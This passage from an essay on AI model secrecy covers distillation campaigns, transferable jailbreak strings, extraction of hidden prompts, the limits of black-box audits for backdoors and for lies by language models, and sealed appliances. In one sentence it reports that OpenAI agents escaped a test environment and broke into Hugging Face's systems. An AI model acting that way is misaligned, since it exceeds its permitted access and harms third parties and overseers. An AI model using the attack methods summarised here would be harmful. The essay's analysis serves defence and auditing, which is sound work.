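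The attack relied on APIs that gave customers detailed information about the probability of each possible next word. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes another defence, which slightly distorts those probabilities according to a private calculation. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker could know the method and still lack the private calculation.

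Distillation copies a model's abilities without recovering its weights. The copier sends the model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. Developers do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can do it against a provider's terms. Early results suggested that such copies were poor. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in hosted AI, cites research in which imitators mostly learned a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities.

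The scale has since grown enormously. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
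| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Individual prompts often looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of variations on one prompt.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA, and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and by 3 August Fedasiuk (2026) had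 discussed the release of Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. So less than two months after Fable 5 came out, its answers had helped to train an open model, even though Fable 5's own weights stayed secret.

It is harder to tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from those answers. NSA, CISA, and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but training a strong model also takes skilled staff and many chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the threat, but it is probably right that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, since a company that collects answers about coding has no need to collect refusals.

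Sealing doesn't prevent distillation, because a buyer can still train another model on the sealed model's answers. An air-gapped server that answered two prompts a second could produce 13 million exchanges in about 75 days. The supplier would see none of the patterns that exposed MiniMax, though it would know who had bought the server. A narrow appliance would be much less useful for distillation, since a tool that only writes discharge letters would provide training data for little else.

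The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which is a form of obscurity. This works best if the copiers don't notice, but the agencies report that copiers already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Altered answers may still make copying more expensive, but a provider that relied on them alone would make the mistake Kerckhoffs described.

### Safeguards that attackers have studied

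Attackers can prepare an attack on a closed model without having its weights. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on closed models. They report success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Both models are obsolete, and newer ones resist jailbreaks much better.

A supplier also can't easily hide which model an appliance runs. One program surveyed by Zhou and colleagues can tell 42 model versions apart, including closed ones, with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, so an attacker could find out whether the appliance contains a public model. Researchers have also reliably extracted hidden instructions from commercial products with simple text prompts, so those instructions shouldn't contain anything that would be dangerous for users to read.

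Secrecy can also make a safeguard look better in tests than it is. A filter may stop every attack in a standard collection but fail against one designed to beat it. Zhou and colleagues cite simple attacks that, when adapted to each target, almost always succeeded against many models with safety training. Testing is therefore more useful when the testers know how the safeguard works, as when OpenAI showed UK testers the reasoning of its safety monitors.

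Even so, a supplier has good reason not to publish the filter itself. An attacker with a copy could privately test millions of prompts and use only those that got through. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment on the provider's live service, where repeated failures can get the account closed. Secrecy then increases the attacker's risk of detection, which is the advantage given in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote. An air-gapped appliance loses most of this advantage because no provider is monitoring its use.

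Anthropic has published the general method behind its Constitutional Classifiers, but not the trained filters. This seems sensible, because outside researchers can criticise the approach and Anthropic can retrain the filters if their details leak.

### Rebuilding software with AI

Suppliers have never been able to hide software completely from people who have the finished program. Reverse engineers can decompile it, translating its machine instructions back into something like source code, though this used to take years for large programs. Encrypting an appliance adds another obstacle, but Eclypsium got past the encryption in the Ivanti gateway.

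AI is making decompilation much faster. By October 2026, hobbyists were using it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026). A website for volunteers who did this work by hand announced that it was closing because AI had damaged the community side of it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically compare their reconstruction with the original program and revise it until the two match, without a person checking each attempt.

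In Anderson's model, better decompilation reduces λ, the factor by which flaws are harder to find without source code. If λ falls from five to one, the attacker who needed 50,000 hours to find a flaw in the engineers' program needs only 10,000. The supplier gains nothing, because its engineers already had the source code. Customers and independent researchers could use the same tools to look for flaws only if the supplier let them obtain the decrypted software, and a sealed appliance is designed to prevent that.

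These results come from games, whose finished programs anyone can buy and copy. To rebuild an appliance's software, an attacker would first have to extract it from the protected machine, and the rebuilt program would not include the model's weights. Still, a supplier should now assume that an attacker who gets the program can soon read it.

### What delay is worth

Even if most secrets leak, defenders of secrecy can argue that delay is valuable. A thief who needs six months to extract a model gets one that is six months older, and a thief who has to spend $1 million may choose another target. Governments often keep the ciphers for classified information secret, presumably after designing them to stay secure if exposed. In that case, secrecy adds to the attacker's work but isn't the only protection.

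The benefit of obscurity depends on how the provider uses the time it gains. A provider benefits if it spends a secret filter's first six months finding weaknesses and training a better filter. The makers of the PIN processors had about 20 years of obscurity, but their designs still failed once outsiders began examining them.

Secrecy also hinders honest people. A hospital can test the model's answers, as any customer of a hosted API can, but it can't check whether its supplier has used the delay well. A researcher who might have reported a flaw can't look for it.

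### What outsiders can learn through an API

An outsider with only API access can send prompts and study the answers, which is enough to show that a model has a particular fault but rarely enough to rule that fault out.

| Question | What an API alone can establish |
|---|---|
| Does the model help with this harmful request? | Yes or no, for the wording and settings tested |
| Is it safe from jailbreaks? | Only that the testers did or didn't find one |
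| Does it contain a backdoor? | Sometimes yes, but never a reliable no |
| Has a closed model changed since last month? | Often, by comparing old and new answers |
| Is it the closed model that the provider advertises? | Not reliably |
| Did the provider count the billed tokens correctly? | No, if some of them are hidden |
| Who can read the prompts? | No |

There are far too many possible prompts for testers to cover, so a model might behave well in a million tests and still fail on a phrase nobody tried. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that results depend on how skilfully an evaluator draws out the model's abilities, and that such tests have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors.

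Even the model's identity can be hard to establish. A provider might save money by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes this problem. If the advertised model has open weights, a customer can run the original and compare the answers. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers did this in mid-2024 with 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different output. Customers of a closed model have no original to run, so they can only compare its answers with those it gave earlier. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks based only on output are often not robust to realistic substitutions.

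More access helps with some questions much more than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, number of queries and access to a model's internals. More queries and larger auditors helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups equally. Internal access was decisive in detecting a developer that passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. In detecting lies by language models, seeing one hidden layer provided most of the improvement.

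The tests of fairness and falsified answers used small models built for the study, so they are weak evidence about leading chatbots. But the result is still useful for negotiating audit access. A supplier that won't reveal its model's internals could offer an auditor more queries instead. That may be a reasonable substitute in a discrimination audit, but a poor one if the auditor suspects the supplier of faking answers.

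Restricted access also limits what outsiders can learn after something goes wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical outside regulator as able to see only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour unless the model's holder cooperates. When OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

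### Sealed but open to inspection

A supplier can reveal how a system works and still stop customers from changing it. Apple does this with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the servers' software so that outside researchers can look for flaws, but the researchers can't alter what runs on Apple's machines. Apple also uses hardware attestation to show users' devices that a server is running published software.

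Apple's design mainly protects users from the company that runs the servers, while a sealed appliance must also protect the supplier from the customer. The method suits both, because an appliance maker could publish its operating system, the program that runs the model and the code that releases the keys, while keeping the keys and weights secret. If publication revealed a way to steal the weights, the design would already have been unsafe, though the supplier would have less time to fix it.

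Developers can also share some secrets with a few trusted outsiders without making them public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

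These arrangements go well beyond an API, but they are voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) observed that outside access depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to an API. A company that lets evaluators in can later narrow their scope or end the agreement. Working inside a company for months may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise it, so outsiders with less access but more independence still have a role.

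For a sealed appliance, attestation could let a customer confirm that an evaluator's report applies to their own machine. The evaluators would examine and test one exact version of the software and model with full access, then publish its digital fingerprint. A hospital could then check that its server was running that version, without seeing the weights. Each update would have a new fingerprint, so the evaluators would have to examine it before the hospital could rely on their report again.
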